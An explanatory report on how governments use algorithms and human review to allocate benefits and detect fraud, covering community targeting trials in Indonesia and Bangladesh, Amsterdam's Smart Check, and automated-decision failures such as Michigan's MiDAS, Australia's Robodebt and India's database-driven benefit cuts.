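The childcare benefits scandal may have made the Dutch civil servants more alert to discrimination, but this too is conjecture, because the experiment did not vary what participants knew about the scandal. The civil servants may also have differed in other ways from the citizens in the earlier experiments.

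The two places also differed in how hard it was to make an exception. In Allegheny County, the racial gap shrank most where screeners usually needed a supervisor's approval for an override, while in Kentucky a few words were enough. The Allegheny study can't prove that the approval rule narrowed the gap, but such a rule might do so by reducing the number of exceptions. When officials make fewer exceptions, their decisions follow the recommendations more closely, including any gap the recommendations contain.

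Full compliance would have narrowed the racial gap in Kentucky. In Virginia, simulations in the 2019 paper suggest it might have widened the gap slightly, though that result was not robust, and it would have been much harsher on young people. Before it restricts exceptions, an agency therefore needs to compare the decisions its officials made without the tool, those the tool recommends and those officials make with it. It should compare people with the same score and break the results down by office, since a statewide gap may come from a few offices that rarely follow the advice.

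## What neighbours and applicants know: community validation

Neighbours, as well as officials, can correct an algorithm. In some anti-poverty programmes they help to choose who gets the money, and researchers have tested this form of community validation in several large trials. Its supporters claim that local people find the poor more accurately than a formula does, that everyone accepts the result more readily, and that villagers can correct a government that is looking for the wrong people. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a village meeting that does badly on the government's measure of poverty could still satisfy the village, and may also be right if that measure is flawed.

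### Two ways to find a poor household

Rich countries can usually check a claimant's income against payslips or tax records. Such records are scarce where most people farm, trade or work informally, so many governments use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from observable traits such as housing and assets. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that fifty or more low- and middle-income countries use one.

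To build the formula, statisticians start with a survey that measured in detail what a sample of households consumed. They then estimate how closely each trait goes with consumption:

log(consumption per person) = a + b₁ × trait 1 + b₂ × trait 2 + …

As with Dakar's property formula, a computer estimates the weights. Staff then go door to door recording only the traits, and the formula uses them to estimate consumption.

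Suppose a formula with invented weights starts from 350,000 rupiah a month per person, adds 10 per cent for a cement wall and 25 per cent for a motorbike, and takes off 10 per cent for each child under five. A family with a cement wall, two small children and no motorbike gets an estimate of about 312,000 rupiah. If the programme pays everyone below 320,000, the family qualifies, but it would not if it had a motorbike. The estimate stays the same even if the father fell ill last month and stopped earning.

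His neighbours probably know that he is ill. In community-based targeting, they choose the recipients themselves, usually at a meeting. A common worry is that the village head's relatives will end up on the list.

### The Indonesian trial

Indonesia had practical reasons to compare the two methods. The World Bank estimated that in 2005–06, 45 per cent of the money in the country's main cash programme went to households that were not poor, while 47 per cent of the poor got nothing. More than 2,000 village officials later refused to take part because of protests over the lists.

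In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government in 640 subvillages, neighbourhoods of 54 households on average. Each selected household got a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, about $3, slightly more than a day's wage. The government fixed the number of recipients in each subvillage beforehand, at about 30 per cent of households overall, and a lottery determined how each one would choose them.

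In 209 subvillages, government staff recorded 49 traits of every household, and a formula fitted for each district picked the households with the lowest estimated consumption. On average the formulas explained 48 per cent of the variation in consumption, so they would have misclassified many households even if the survey had been run perfectly.

In 214 others, residents held a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the best-off household and the other for the poorest, and wrote each household's name on a card. He held up two cards, asked which household was better off, and hung them in that order. Then he placed a third card relative to those two, and so on until every household was on the string. The meetings took 1.7 hours on average, and 45 per cent of households attended. Nobody there knew how many households would be paid, which made it harder to haggle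 over who got the last payment.

The remaining 217 subvillages used a hybrid. Residents ranked everyone in the same way, but the facilitator warned them that government staff would check the poorest households on the string. Staff visited one and a half times as many households as there were payments, and the formula determined which of them were paid.

Just before the trial, Alatas and colleagues measured the consumption of about nine households in each subvillage. They counted an error when a household consuming less than roughly $2 a day per person (adjusted for local prices) got nothing, or when one consuming more than that was paid. Each method's figure in the table is its estimated effect added to the average for the proxy means test.

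| | Proxy means test | Community meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 households | 300 | 331 | 329 |
| Complaints in the comment box, per subvillage | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Subvillage heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Correlation of the ranking with measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
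| Correlation with households' view of their own poverty | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Administrative cost per village | $146 | $65 | $166 |
| The same, with residents' time included | $153 | $110 | $213 |

On the government's measure, the proxy means test made about 30 fewer errors per 1,000 households. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, since it was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The difference is also small compared with the roughly 300 errors the proxy means test still made. Of every 1,000 households, about 353 were poor. The test missed 183 of them and paid 117 households that were not poor.

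Most of the community's extra errors were payments to households slightly above the line. Among the poorest half of the poor, the meetings did about as well as the formula. Alatas and colleagues also simulated a larger programme paying 100,000 rupiah a month. It would have cut the poverty rate from 33.9 per cent to 31.5 per cent with the formula and to 32.0 per cent with meetings. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

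Fatigue may explain some of the errors. The facilitator drew the cards in random order, and the meetings misjudged the first household about 5.6 percentage points less often than the last, although this estimate falls just short of the usual standards of statistical significance. Early in the evening, residents were at least as accurate as the formula. Ranking fewer households at each meeting might be an inexpensive way to improve accuracy.

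### A different idea of poverty

The table's correlations suggest another reason for the meetings' errors. The villagers may have been ranking something other than consumption. Before the trial, interviewers had privately asked residents to rank some of their neighbours and to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The meetings' lists were much closer to these answers than the formula's lists were, but further from measured consumption.

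Residents could also have been bad at judging consumption. Alatas and colleagues tested this by checking whether neighbours' private rankings still predicted a household's consumption after controlling for the information used in the formula. They did, so residents had some information about consumption that the formula lacked, though they did not rank households by consumption alone.

Among households that consumed the same amount per person, villagers at the meetings ranked those headed by widows as considerably poorer, and large families and relatives of local leaders as better off. Large families may save by sharing a kitchen and a roof, and leaders' relatives may be able to borrow from rich relations in a bad year. Villagers ranked families that spent a lot on tobacco and alcohol as poorer, so they don't seem to have used the money to punish bad habits.

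The villagers seem to have judged how well a household could earn and cope with trouble, rather than what it consumed last month. Some of these patterns could have less flattering explanations. Private rankings also placed households with a poorly educated head lower, and residents may have thought such households deserved more help, or may have given too much weight to schooling as a visible sign of poverty. But people placed themselves on the ladder in a similar way, which favours the view that villagers were judging earning ability and resilience.

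People in these villages seem to have widely shared the same idea of poverty. Half of the meetings took place in the daytime, which raised the share of households represented by women by about ten percentage points, to 49 per cent, without changing the results. In half of the community and hybrid subvillages, only local leaders and others the subvillage head invited could attend, up to seven people in total. These small meetings produced no more errors than the open ones. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive payments under open community meetings than under the formula.

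Whether the government should adopt the villagers' idea of poverty is a question of values, and comparing error rates can't settle it. Community meetings also have a practical limit, because villagers can judge who is poorest in their own village but not whether that village is poorer than the next. The trial avoided this problem by fixing the number of payments in each place. Alatas and colleagues estimate that if the government had also used the formula's scores to move payments between places, the formula's advantage over the community methods would have doubled to about six percentage points.

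### Why the hybrid disappointed

The hybrid cost the most, made as many errors as the meetings and pleased people less. Alatas and colleagues conclude that it wasn't justified. Its main purpose was to stop local leaders from diverting the money, and in these villages they weren't doing so.

It also combined the two methods poorly. A family had to be selected by both to be paid, so either one could wrongly exclude it. Say a subvillage has 54 households and 16 payments. Staff visit the 24 households that the meeting ranked poorest, and the formula removes eight. If the meeting wrongly ranks a poor family 30th, nobody visits it, so the formula can't correct the mistake. The formula may also remove a widow whom the meeting correctly ranked third, because she lives in a large house.

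An official who sees a score can examine a case where she and the algorithm disagree and consider which is right, but nobody did that here. Villagers decided at the meeting which households staff would visit, and staff then used only the formula to choose among those households. Villagers had also spent an evening reaching a decision that the government then partly overturned.

Alatas and colleagues suggest reversing the order, so that the formula draws up a list and residents add very poor households that it missed. *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance* (2022) instead keeps the form of a proxy means test but fits its weights to rankings from community meetings rather than to measured consumption. If villages consistently rank widows lower, the formula will too. This would build residents' aims into a rule that staff can apply and check anywhere, but it would lose what residents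 know about a particular family, because the formula still uses only recorded traits. The paper illustrates the method with data from Burkina Faso and Indonesia but does not show that people would accept the lists.

### Larger payments and a national programme

People who behave honestly when $3 is at stake may behave differently when the sum is $1,000. *Community Targeting at Scale*, by Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, reports a second Indonesian trial, from 2010–11, in which the chosen families received almost $1,000 over six years. A lottery assigned 200 villages to a proxy means test and 100 to community meetings. The meetings considered over 120,000 households for about 6,300 places.

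The meetings still favoured the poor. A household that consumed twice as much as another had 68 per cent lower odds of selection, compared with 59 per cent lower in the first trial. (Odds 59 per cent lower would mean, for example, about a 15 per cent chance of payment instead of 30 per cent.) Residents and village heads were again more satisfied with the process than those in villages that used the formula. But when interviewers showed the final list to people in the villages that held meetings, they wanted to change it about as much as people elsewhere did, unlike in the first trial.

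In the second trial, residents began with a list of households selected by the proxy means test, enough to fill about 75 per cent of the places, and could then add or remove names. This is close to the reversed hybrid that Alatas and colleagues had proposed. The trial therefore did not test local knowledge alone, and the formula may explain some of its success. In another 100 villages, residents could only add names, and selection there was somewhat less closely tied to low consumption.

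In April 2020, when the pandemic had made the government's poverty data out of date, Indonesia let village governments choose who received emergency payments. By November, more than 8 million households had received money. Villages ran the process without outside facilitators. The village head appointed a committee of at least three people, which asked neighbourhood leaders for names, and a public meeting reviewed the list.

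Selection favoured the poor less strongly here. A household with twice the consumption of another had 38 per cent lower odds of being selected. But households already on other programmes, including many of the poorest, could not apply. When Sumarto and colleagues counted the new payments together with the old programmes, the odds were 56 per cent lower.

No group of villages used a proxy means test in 2020, so the researchers had to simulate one. The recipients whom villages chose were about 13 per cent richer than those the simulated formula would have picked. By the same measure, the gap was about 6 per cent in the first trial and 10 per cent in the second. The simulation makes the formula look better than it would have been in practice, because it uses asset data collected at the same time as the consumption figures. The government's real data were mostly five years old, which was why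 it had turned to the villages. The national results are therefore good evidence that ordinary village governments can direct money towards poorer people, but weak evidence about whether a real formula would have done better that spring.

In the few countries studied, favouritism has been a smaller problem than critics expected. Trachtman, writing on the GlobalDev blog, describes the evidence as mixed: local leaders in Indonesia distorted selection relatively little, and in Malawi some capture occurred without making selection less accurate. Leaders have more time to learn how to manipulate a programme that pays out every year than one that pays out once.

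### How much neighbours know

The case for local accuracy depends largely on neighbours knowing about recent misfortunes that a formula misses, such as the father's illness. Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2026) tested this in Central Java in *How much do our neighbors really know?*. Participants ranked other members of their community on several measures of welfare, some more sensitive to recent events than others. According to FKP (2022), an Indonesian seminar series, the study involved 300 families and used consumption, neediness and assets as measures. If neighbours notice recent misfortunes, their rankings should follow the more sensitive measures. Trachtman and colleagues found little evidence that they did.

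This doesn't contradict the finding that neighbours know more than the formula. They may know about lasting differences, such as who owns land elsewhere or has a steady job, but know less about who had a bad month. In the first Indonesian trial, a recent loss of income made no clear difference to the meetings' rankings among households with equal consumption. This is only weak evidence for that explanation, because the lost income may already have lowered the household's consumption.

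Bangladesh's results were worse for the meetings. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, measured consumption for 5,006 households in 180 neighbourhoods and compared several ways of finding the poorest 21 per cent. The proxy means test used machine learning on 45 traits. Another model estimated consumption from 1,578 statistics about how people used their mobile phones, such as how often they topped up their credit. The community meetings brought together 12 to 25 residents, who ranked households on a string as in Indonesia. Of every 1,000 households, 210 belonged to the target group, and each method found a different number of them:

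| Method | Correlation with measured consumption | Poor households found, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 0.65 | 109 |
| Phone records | 0.23 | 67 |
| Households' own ratings | 0.40 | 63 |
| Neighbours' private ratings | 0.23 | 59 |
| Community meeting | 0.15 | 55 |
| Lottery | 0.00 | 44 |

The meetings found only about 11 more poor households than a lottery would have. Neighbours' private ratings matched households' consumption somewhat better than the results of the public meetings did. Residents may have held back in public, or they may have weighed factors other than consumption at the meetings.

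Measuring poverty by consumption again favoured the proxy means test. The meetings had to identify households with the lowest socioeconomic status, a broader idea, and they were more likely than the formula to choose widows and widowers. But this difference explains less of the formula's advantage here than in Indonesia, because the formula still did better than the meetings when Aiken and colleagues used people's own view of their wealth as the standard. The researchers also call their formula a best case, since few governments fit theirs so carefully.

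*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, a presentation of the same research by Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues, reports that adding the community's rankings to the proxy means test did not meaningfully improve it. Officials' valuations had likewise added almost nothing to the property formula in Dakar. When a formula already uses good data on what it predicts, local knowledge seems to add little to its accuracy, at least when people give it as a ranking.

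### Cost and scale

Local selection is not always cheaper. In Indonesia, the meetings cost less than half as much as the proxy means test. Blumenstock and colleagues give figures for Bangladesh that point the other way:

cost of the proxy means test = $52,900 + $1.25 per household

cost of community meetings = $19,300 + $2.33 per household

With 100,000 households, the formula would cost about $178,000 and the meetings about $252,000, excluding residents' time. But the Bangladeshi survey was unusually cheap, and the researchers consider $4 per household more typical. At that price, the formula would cost about $453,000, and the meetings would again be the cheaper option.

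The phone model cost about $47,000 regardless of how many people it covered, so it suits programmes that must screen many people to distribute a small budget. Blumenstock and colleagues estimate that in Bangladesh it would do more good than the proxy means test if the budget were below about $4 per household screened. That threshold rises to $15 if the survey costs $4 per household. The actual programme had about $50 per household. GiveDirectly, the charity that ran the programme, reports that phone records beat community selection in Togo and Malawi, though it has an interest in a method it helped develop.

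When a government chooses between community meetings and a formula, the cost of selection may matter less than the problems that follow. In Indonesia, staff had difficulty handing out the payments in 13.5 per cent of subvillages that used the formula and about 7 per cent of those that held community meetings.

### Does taking part make people accept the result?

In Indonesia, satisfaction was just as high where only a few leaders had attended the meetings as where the whole subvillage could. Having a say therefore doesn't seem to explain why people were happier with the meetings. Residents may have liked the list itself, or liked knowing that someone local had drawn it up.

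Blumenstock and colleagues report that people in Bangladesh, too, were more satisfied with community selection and thought it fairer, although it was far less accurate. An agency that treated satisfaction as proof of accuracy would have wrongly concluded that community selection was more accurate.

Niger is an important exception. Premand and Schnitzer (2021), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, studied a national cash programme in which a lottery assigned 318 villages to community selection, a proxy means test or a formula for finding households short of food. The proxy means test was better at identifying households with low consumption. Households that received nothing considered both formulas more legitimate than community selection, and the researchers found signs of manipulation and poor information in the communities' choices.

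Community selection doesn't reliably lead residents to accept the results. Whether they prefer a meeting or a formula that nobody in the village controls may depend on whether they trust their neighbours to choose fairly. That might explain why Niger differed from Indonesia, but it is a guess, because the programmes also differed in how meetings were run and who was asked about the results.

### What applicants know about themselves

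Applicants know things about their own lives that neighbours can only guess. In Bangladesh, people's ratings of their own wealth agreed with measured consumption better than their neighbours' ratings or the meetings did. But nobody's payment depended on how they rated themselves. More people would say they were poor if it got them $300, and Aiken and colleagues doubt that a programme could rely on such answers.

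A programme can still use applicants' knowledge if it relies on what they do rather than what they say. Under self-targeting, households that think they qualify have to apply, and officials then check them. A well-off family may decide that the trip and the interview aren't worth it. In a trial across 600 Indonesian villages, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues found that self-targeting reached poorer people than a proxy means test and cost less to administer (*Targeting the poor*, a report for the research funder 3ie). The applicants' decisions and the officials' checks served different purposes, unlike the parts of the hybrid.

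Employment offices face a similar problem in predicting which newly unemployed people will struggle to find work. Van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Re-Employment*, compared three forecasts for the same people in Germany: the jobseeker's own, the caseworker's, and that of a machine-learning model trained on administrative records. Jobseekers' forecasts sometimes contained information that was missing from the model, as did caseworkers' forecasts to a lesser extent. For example, a jobseeker may know that a former employer has promised to take her back.

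That comparison measured how well each source predicted, but did not test whether asking jobseekers for a forecast would lead offices to give better help. Jobseekers might also answer differently if their answers affected how the office treated them. For example, a jobseeker might sound pessimistic to get a training course, or hopeful so that the office leaves her alone.

### Consulting people before the system exists

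Affected people can rank households or correct a list without changing the programme's design, but they can also take part earlier, while a city is still deciding what its model should do. Amsterdam tried this with Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation before the city paid out. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

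The developers tried hard to build a fair system. They chose a model whose workings staff could inspect and left out facts such as nationality and gender. When tests showed that the model still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, they adjusted the training data to reduce the gap. They also consulted the city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates.

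The council opposed the project. Its members worried about discrimination, and they also questioned whether the city should treat people who asked for help as possible cheats. A more accurate model could not have settled that question, just as a better estimate of consumption could not settle how much a widow in an Indonesian village deserves.

Amsterdam went ahead with a pilot on real applications. The model was biased again, this time against Dutch nationals and women, and it did no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned Smart Check in late 2023.

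The council had objected mainly to the purpose of the system, but the city stopped the pilot because the system did not work, so the outcome did not prove the council right. If the system had worked, the disagreement about purpose would have remained. The project also cannot show whether consulting clients produces better models, because Amsterdam did not build a second version without them for comparison. Unlike the Indonesian villagers, who had the power to decide who was paid, the council could only advise, so the city could run the pilot over its objections.

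## Checking facts before acting: what happened when review was removed

Amsterdam's Smart Check could only send a welfare application to a caseworker for a closer look. Other governments have let a computer's comparison of records lead directly to a debt, a fraud finding or a stopped pension, leaving the person affected to show that the decision was wrong. Michigan, Australia and two Indian states later had to recheck or cancel many of these decisions, which gives some evidence of what the missing checks would have found.

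### From a mismatch to a penalty

An automated checking system links records that seem to belong to the same person, such as a benefit claim and an employer's tax return. It then draws a conclusion from any mismatch, for example that the person hid some earnings, and the agency stops a payment or demands money back. That conclusion may be wrong because the software joined the records of two people with similar names. It may also be wrong when the records are correct, because people can have honest reasons for a mismatch.

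As with the hostel in the Universal Credit example, one phone call before the agency acts can find these mistakes. Without that call, the claimant has to prove that she didn't earn the money or doesn't own the car.

Agencies that skip the call rely on appeals to correct their errors. How many errors appeals correct depends on three things:

share of errors corrected = n × a × s

Here n is the share of wrongly treated people who receive a notice they can understand, a is the share of those people who appeal, and s is the share of their appeals that succeed. If n is 60 per cent, a is 30 per cent and s is 90 per cent, appeals correct only about 16 of every 100 errors, even though most appeals succeed. An agency therefore cannot conclude from a low number of appeals that its decisions are sound, because unreadable notices also reduce appeals.

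### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, and for nearly two years used it to accuse people of fraud without active human oversight. The state later reviewed fraud findings made by the system and found that 93 per cent were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). According to the University of Michigan (2024), about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

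Many of the errors seem to have happened simply because the system lacked data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes state records that point to a major fault in importing data, so the system often issued fraud accusations based on incomplete information. A clerk who opened the file might have noticed the gap, and a claimant could have filled it if the agency had asked. But a rule blocking any fraud finding while a required entry was empty would have prevented such errors without anyone reading the file.

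For that reason, the 93 per cent doesn't measure the effect of removing staff, who might have made many of the same mistakes with the same incomplete data. A better measure would compare the computer's error rate with the rate for fraud findings that involved staff. Even that comparison could mislead, because Michigan did not divide cases between staff and computer at random. For example, if staff mainly handled claimants who had answered a letter, their findings could be more accurate because of the answers rather than their judgement.

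Appeals did little to help. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, the agency failed to notify people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. The fraud finding was upheld in only 8 per cent of the appeals that did go ahead. The error rate was almost the same among appeals as among fraud findings in general, though it should have been higher because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. The figures come from different sets of cases, but they suggest that people who never appealed were about as likely to be innocent as those who did.

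The state said that a person had reviewed every automatic fraud flag since August 2015. Michigan Public (2016) reported that many people involved in the process doubted this.

### Averaged incomes in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) used between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, examined the scheme in 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview from the Commission's report.

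DHS had compared benefit records with employers' tax data for years. Staff used to pick about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment seemed most likely. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, asked the employer for details of each payment. Robodebt removed most of this work. DHS now sent the recipient the employer's figure and asked her to explain any difference online. If she didn't reply, or if she agreed with the figure, the system spread it evenly over the period the employer had given:

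averaged income = employer's total ÷ number of fortnights in the period

Wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce that fortnight's benefit, the system inferred an overpayment and added a 10 per cent penalty.

A woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, a simplified version of such rules, the system calculates that DHS overpaid her by A$200 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. It then bills her for A$2,600 plus a penalty of A$260, although she owes nothing.

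Averaging gives the right total if income is the same every fortnight, or if the person was on benefits for the whole period and every extra dollar reduced her benefit by the same amount. But according to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, fewer than 3 per cent of people on youth payments had a stable income over a financial year, and no more than 10 per cent did on any of the other payments it lists. Averaging could also miss real overpayments. If someone concealed A$1,000 from a single fortnight's work and earned nothing else all year, her average would be A$38 a fortnight, too low to affect her benefit under the rule above.

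DHS could have expected most people not to reply, because only about 40 per cent had made contact in its 2015 pilots. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked, and staff had left out the compliance team's phone number so that recipients would respond online. Those who wanted to contest a debt might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's own website had advised keeping them for six months. People who did log on could still be given a debt for answering truthfully. If the woman in the example confirmed that she had earned A$13,000 that year, the system would use her answer to create the debt.

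From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the scheme raised debts against about 433,000 people. Some of the people affected by the unlawful method had been overpaid. Nobody has worked out how much each person would have owed based on actual fortnightly earnings, so the number who owed nothing is unknown.

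### People who noticed, and a scheme that continued

People had spotted Robodebt's flaw before the scheme began, so having more people in the process would not necessarily have prevented it. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the policy department while it was preparing that proposal. It found that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, in 2017. In April that year, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law.

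Adding staff did not correct the averaging rule. DHS ran a manual version in 2015 that relied on the same tax data when people didn't respond. It later hired many temporary workers to handle enquiries because the online system worked so badly. According to figures in the Australian Government's response to the inquiry, about four fifths of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews belonged to the phases that began in early 2017 or later. A caseworker could have prevented a false debt by ringing the employer, but applying the averaging rule by hand would have produced the same debt as the computer did.

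Some recipients appealed, and tribunal members set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them. DHS followed the tribunal's directions in each case but otherwise ignored its reasoning. Since the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, other recipients had little chance of learning about them. When a woman named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, DHS recalculated her debt as zero instead of defending averaging. DHS settled a similar case and accepted a court declaration against averaging only later that year, after the government's top legal adviser had rejected the method.

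An appeal can correct one person's debt but leave the rule in place for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important tribunal decisions, explaining automated decisions in plain language and, in general, suspending recovery while a person disputes a debt. The government accepted all its recommendations, at least in principle. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms do more to protect individual rights than to remove the deeper causes of such schemes. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) claims that in some current Australian programmes a reviewer can only order the system to make the decision again. If so, an appeal could correct wrong data but not a wrong rule.

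### Field checks in Telangana and Haryana

In India, the errors were more often cases of mistaken identity. The state of Telangana gives poor families cards for subsidised food, but not if they own a car. Since 2016 it has used a system called Samagra Vedika to search up to 30 government databases for reasons to exclude a family. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the system uses machine learning to link records that appear to belong to the same person. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, whose husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. The system confused him with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali, and the family could not get its card back.

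In April 2022, the Supreme Court of India (2022) considered a complaint that the state had cancelled 1.9 million cards without giving the families a hearing, and ordered the state to check all of them in the field. Officials received about 492,000 applications for a check. By July, they had processed 205,734 of these and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent.

That percentage is not a reliable error rate for the algorithm. Three quarters of the cancelled cards had no application, and nobody knows whether those families no longer qualified or never heard about the check. Officials may also have turned down some eligible families a second time. When Bee's supporters traced the car to its real owner, officials admitted the error but refused her again, wrongly saying that her family's income was too high. On the other hand, some families may have become eligible only after they lost their cards. Amnesty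 International (2024) tried to audit the system but could not finish because it had trouble getting access to the software.

In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, a state official said the algorithm had raised the efficiency of filtering out spurious applications from 84 to as much as 95 per cent. A filter can catch nearly all false applications and still reject many honest ones, so this figure doesn't answer Bee's complaint. The state has a better argument against going back to the old system, which it says gave officials wide discretion and led to corruption. But the state could have kept the computer search and told each family which vehicle the search had found. With a registration number, Bee could have shown years earlier that the car was not her husband's.

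The state of Haryana links benefits to a family database, the Parivar Pehchan Patra, which draws on registers of births, deaths, property and income. In the Haryana Assembly's *Response to Calling Attention Motion No. 23* (2023), the government reported that it had halted old-age allowances for 63,353 people because of this database and restored 44,050 of them after field checks. Almost 70 per cent of the halts were therefore wrong. Of the remaining 19,303 people, 17,661 had died, according to the death register.

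The government presented these figures in defence of the system. The wrongful halts amounted to only about 2.4 per cent of the 1.81 million people receiving the allowance. Most recipients are alive and eligible, so even a low rate of false matches can produce more wrongful halts than correct ones. An agency that reports overall accuracy can therefore overlook how often it is wrong when it stops a payment.

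Some living people had lost their allowance because of a mistake on a form. Anyone registering a death has to enter the dead person's Aadhaar number, India's national identity number. Some relatives entered their own, and the database marked those relatives as dead. The software could have prevented this without a visit from an official by comparing the name on the death registration with the name attached to the number. A phone call before stopping the money would also have worked, and would have caught other errors.

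After the payments stopped, meeting an official face to face did not always help. Dhuli Chand, aged 102, went to government offices five times after the database marked him as dead, and his family went at least ten times. Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) reports that officials restored his pension only after he rode through town in a mock wedding procession and met a local politician. Another man persuaded officials to correct the family database, then found that he was still listed as dead in a second one. These officials could see that the record was wrong, but seem to have lacked the authority or the means to correct it.

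Haryana was more careful when it started a payment than when it stopped one. It used the database to find people who qualified for the old-age allowance but had never received it, and asked for their consent before enrolling them. About 10 per cent declined because the information about them was incorrect. Nearly 104,000 others began to receive the allowance, which is a benefit of linking records. Checking with people before stopping a payment would have let them correct the record while they were still being paid.

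### When officials were there

Telangana's officials were supposed to be a safeguard. They had to consult the algorithm before deciding, but could override it if they gave reasons and evidence. Both are hard to provide when nobody visits the family.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a stronger warning against relying on the presence of officials. In a 2026 opinion article, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh cite it as an example of what happens when governments delegate decisions to algorithms. They write that a self-learning system wrongly accused about 35,000 families of fraud, and that parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros they did not owe.

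Tax officials examined the applications that the risk-scoring system selected and demanded the money back. They applied the law so strictly that a small paperwork mistake could cost parents a whole year's allowance, and many parents could not find out what they had done wrong. Automation bias may have played a part, but an official who ignored the risk score and applied the same rule would still have ruined an honest family. The families needed a rule that set the repayment in proportion to the mistake, and a letter naming the missing document or payment so that they could supply it.

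### Automating approvals but not refusals

Some governments still want less human involvement in individual cases. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, the United Arab Emirates announced in April 2026 that half of its government services would run within two years on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Under the plan, these systems would decide and act without human intervention. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They also point to Arkansas and Idaho, where algorithms replaced nurses in assessing home care and some disabled people lost 20 to 50 per cent of their care before courts intervened.

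The systems in these precedents were much simpler than agentic AI. Robodebt followed fixed rules and could not request a payslip from an employer, whereas a newer system perhaps could. Whether the Emirati plan repeats the old failures will depend on if its systems check the facts before acting, and on which decisions they make. Automatically renewing a valid licence carries little risk for the holder, but automatically stopping a widow's pension could leave her unable to pay her rent.

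*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the Canadian government's published assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity and approves the eligibility of some routine ones. Only an officer can refuse an application, and an officer still checks the automatically approved applicants for other grounds to exclude them. Officers don't see the sorting rules or the system's analysis, which should protect them from automation bias but also makes them less likely to notice a bad rule.

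This design prevents the software from rejecting someone because of a false match, but it doesn't give applicants reasons they can answer. The model is a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions, and government reviewers praised it as transparent. But the published assessment gives little detail about which facts the model uses or how it sorts applications, and many of the documents on bias testing are not public. Das and colleagues also read discussions among applicants on Reddit, including one about a friend who wanted to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours, and had declared C$1,500 for the stay. A human officer refused his application, and the letter gave insufficient finances for the trip as the reason, without stating how much money would have been enough. Keeping a person in charge therefore does not guarantee a useful explanation.

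Sorting can also harm applicants who haven't been refused. In forum posts, applicants described waiting while a job offer was about to lapse or a baby was due. The posts can't show whether the algorithm caused any of these delays, and the people who post are not typical of all applicants. But someone whose application goes into a slower queue has no decision to appeal while she waits.

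## Making human review effective: allocation, design and working conditions

Sending a case to a person can delay it, and it can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A reviewer reduces errors only if she corrects more of them than she creates. That depends on the share of the algorithm's outputs that are wrong (p), the share of wrong outputs she catches (h) and the share of correct outputs she wrongly reverses (f). Review helps when:

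p × h > (1 − p) × f

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 outputs, correct 60 per cent of the wrong ones and reverse 2 per cent of the correct ones. If 5 per cent of the outputs are wrong, the reviewers correct 300 of the 500 errors but introduce 190 new ones, leaving 390. If only 1 per cent are wrong, they correct 60 of the 100 errors but introduce 198, so the total rises to 238. The break-even error rate is f ÷ (h + f), where h is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct and f is the share of correct outputs that they reverse. Here it is about 3.2 per cent, so if the algorithm improves, the same reviewers can start to add more errors than they remove.

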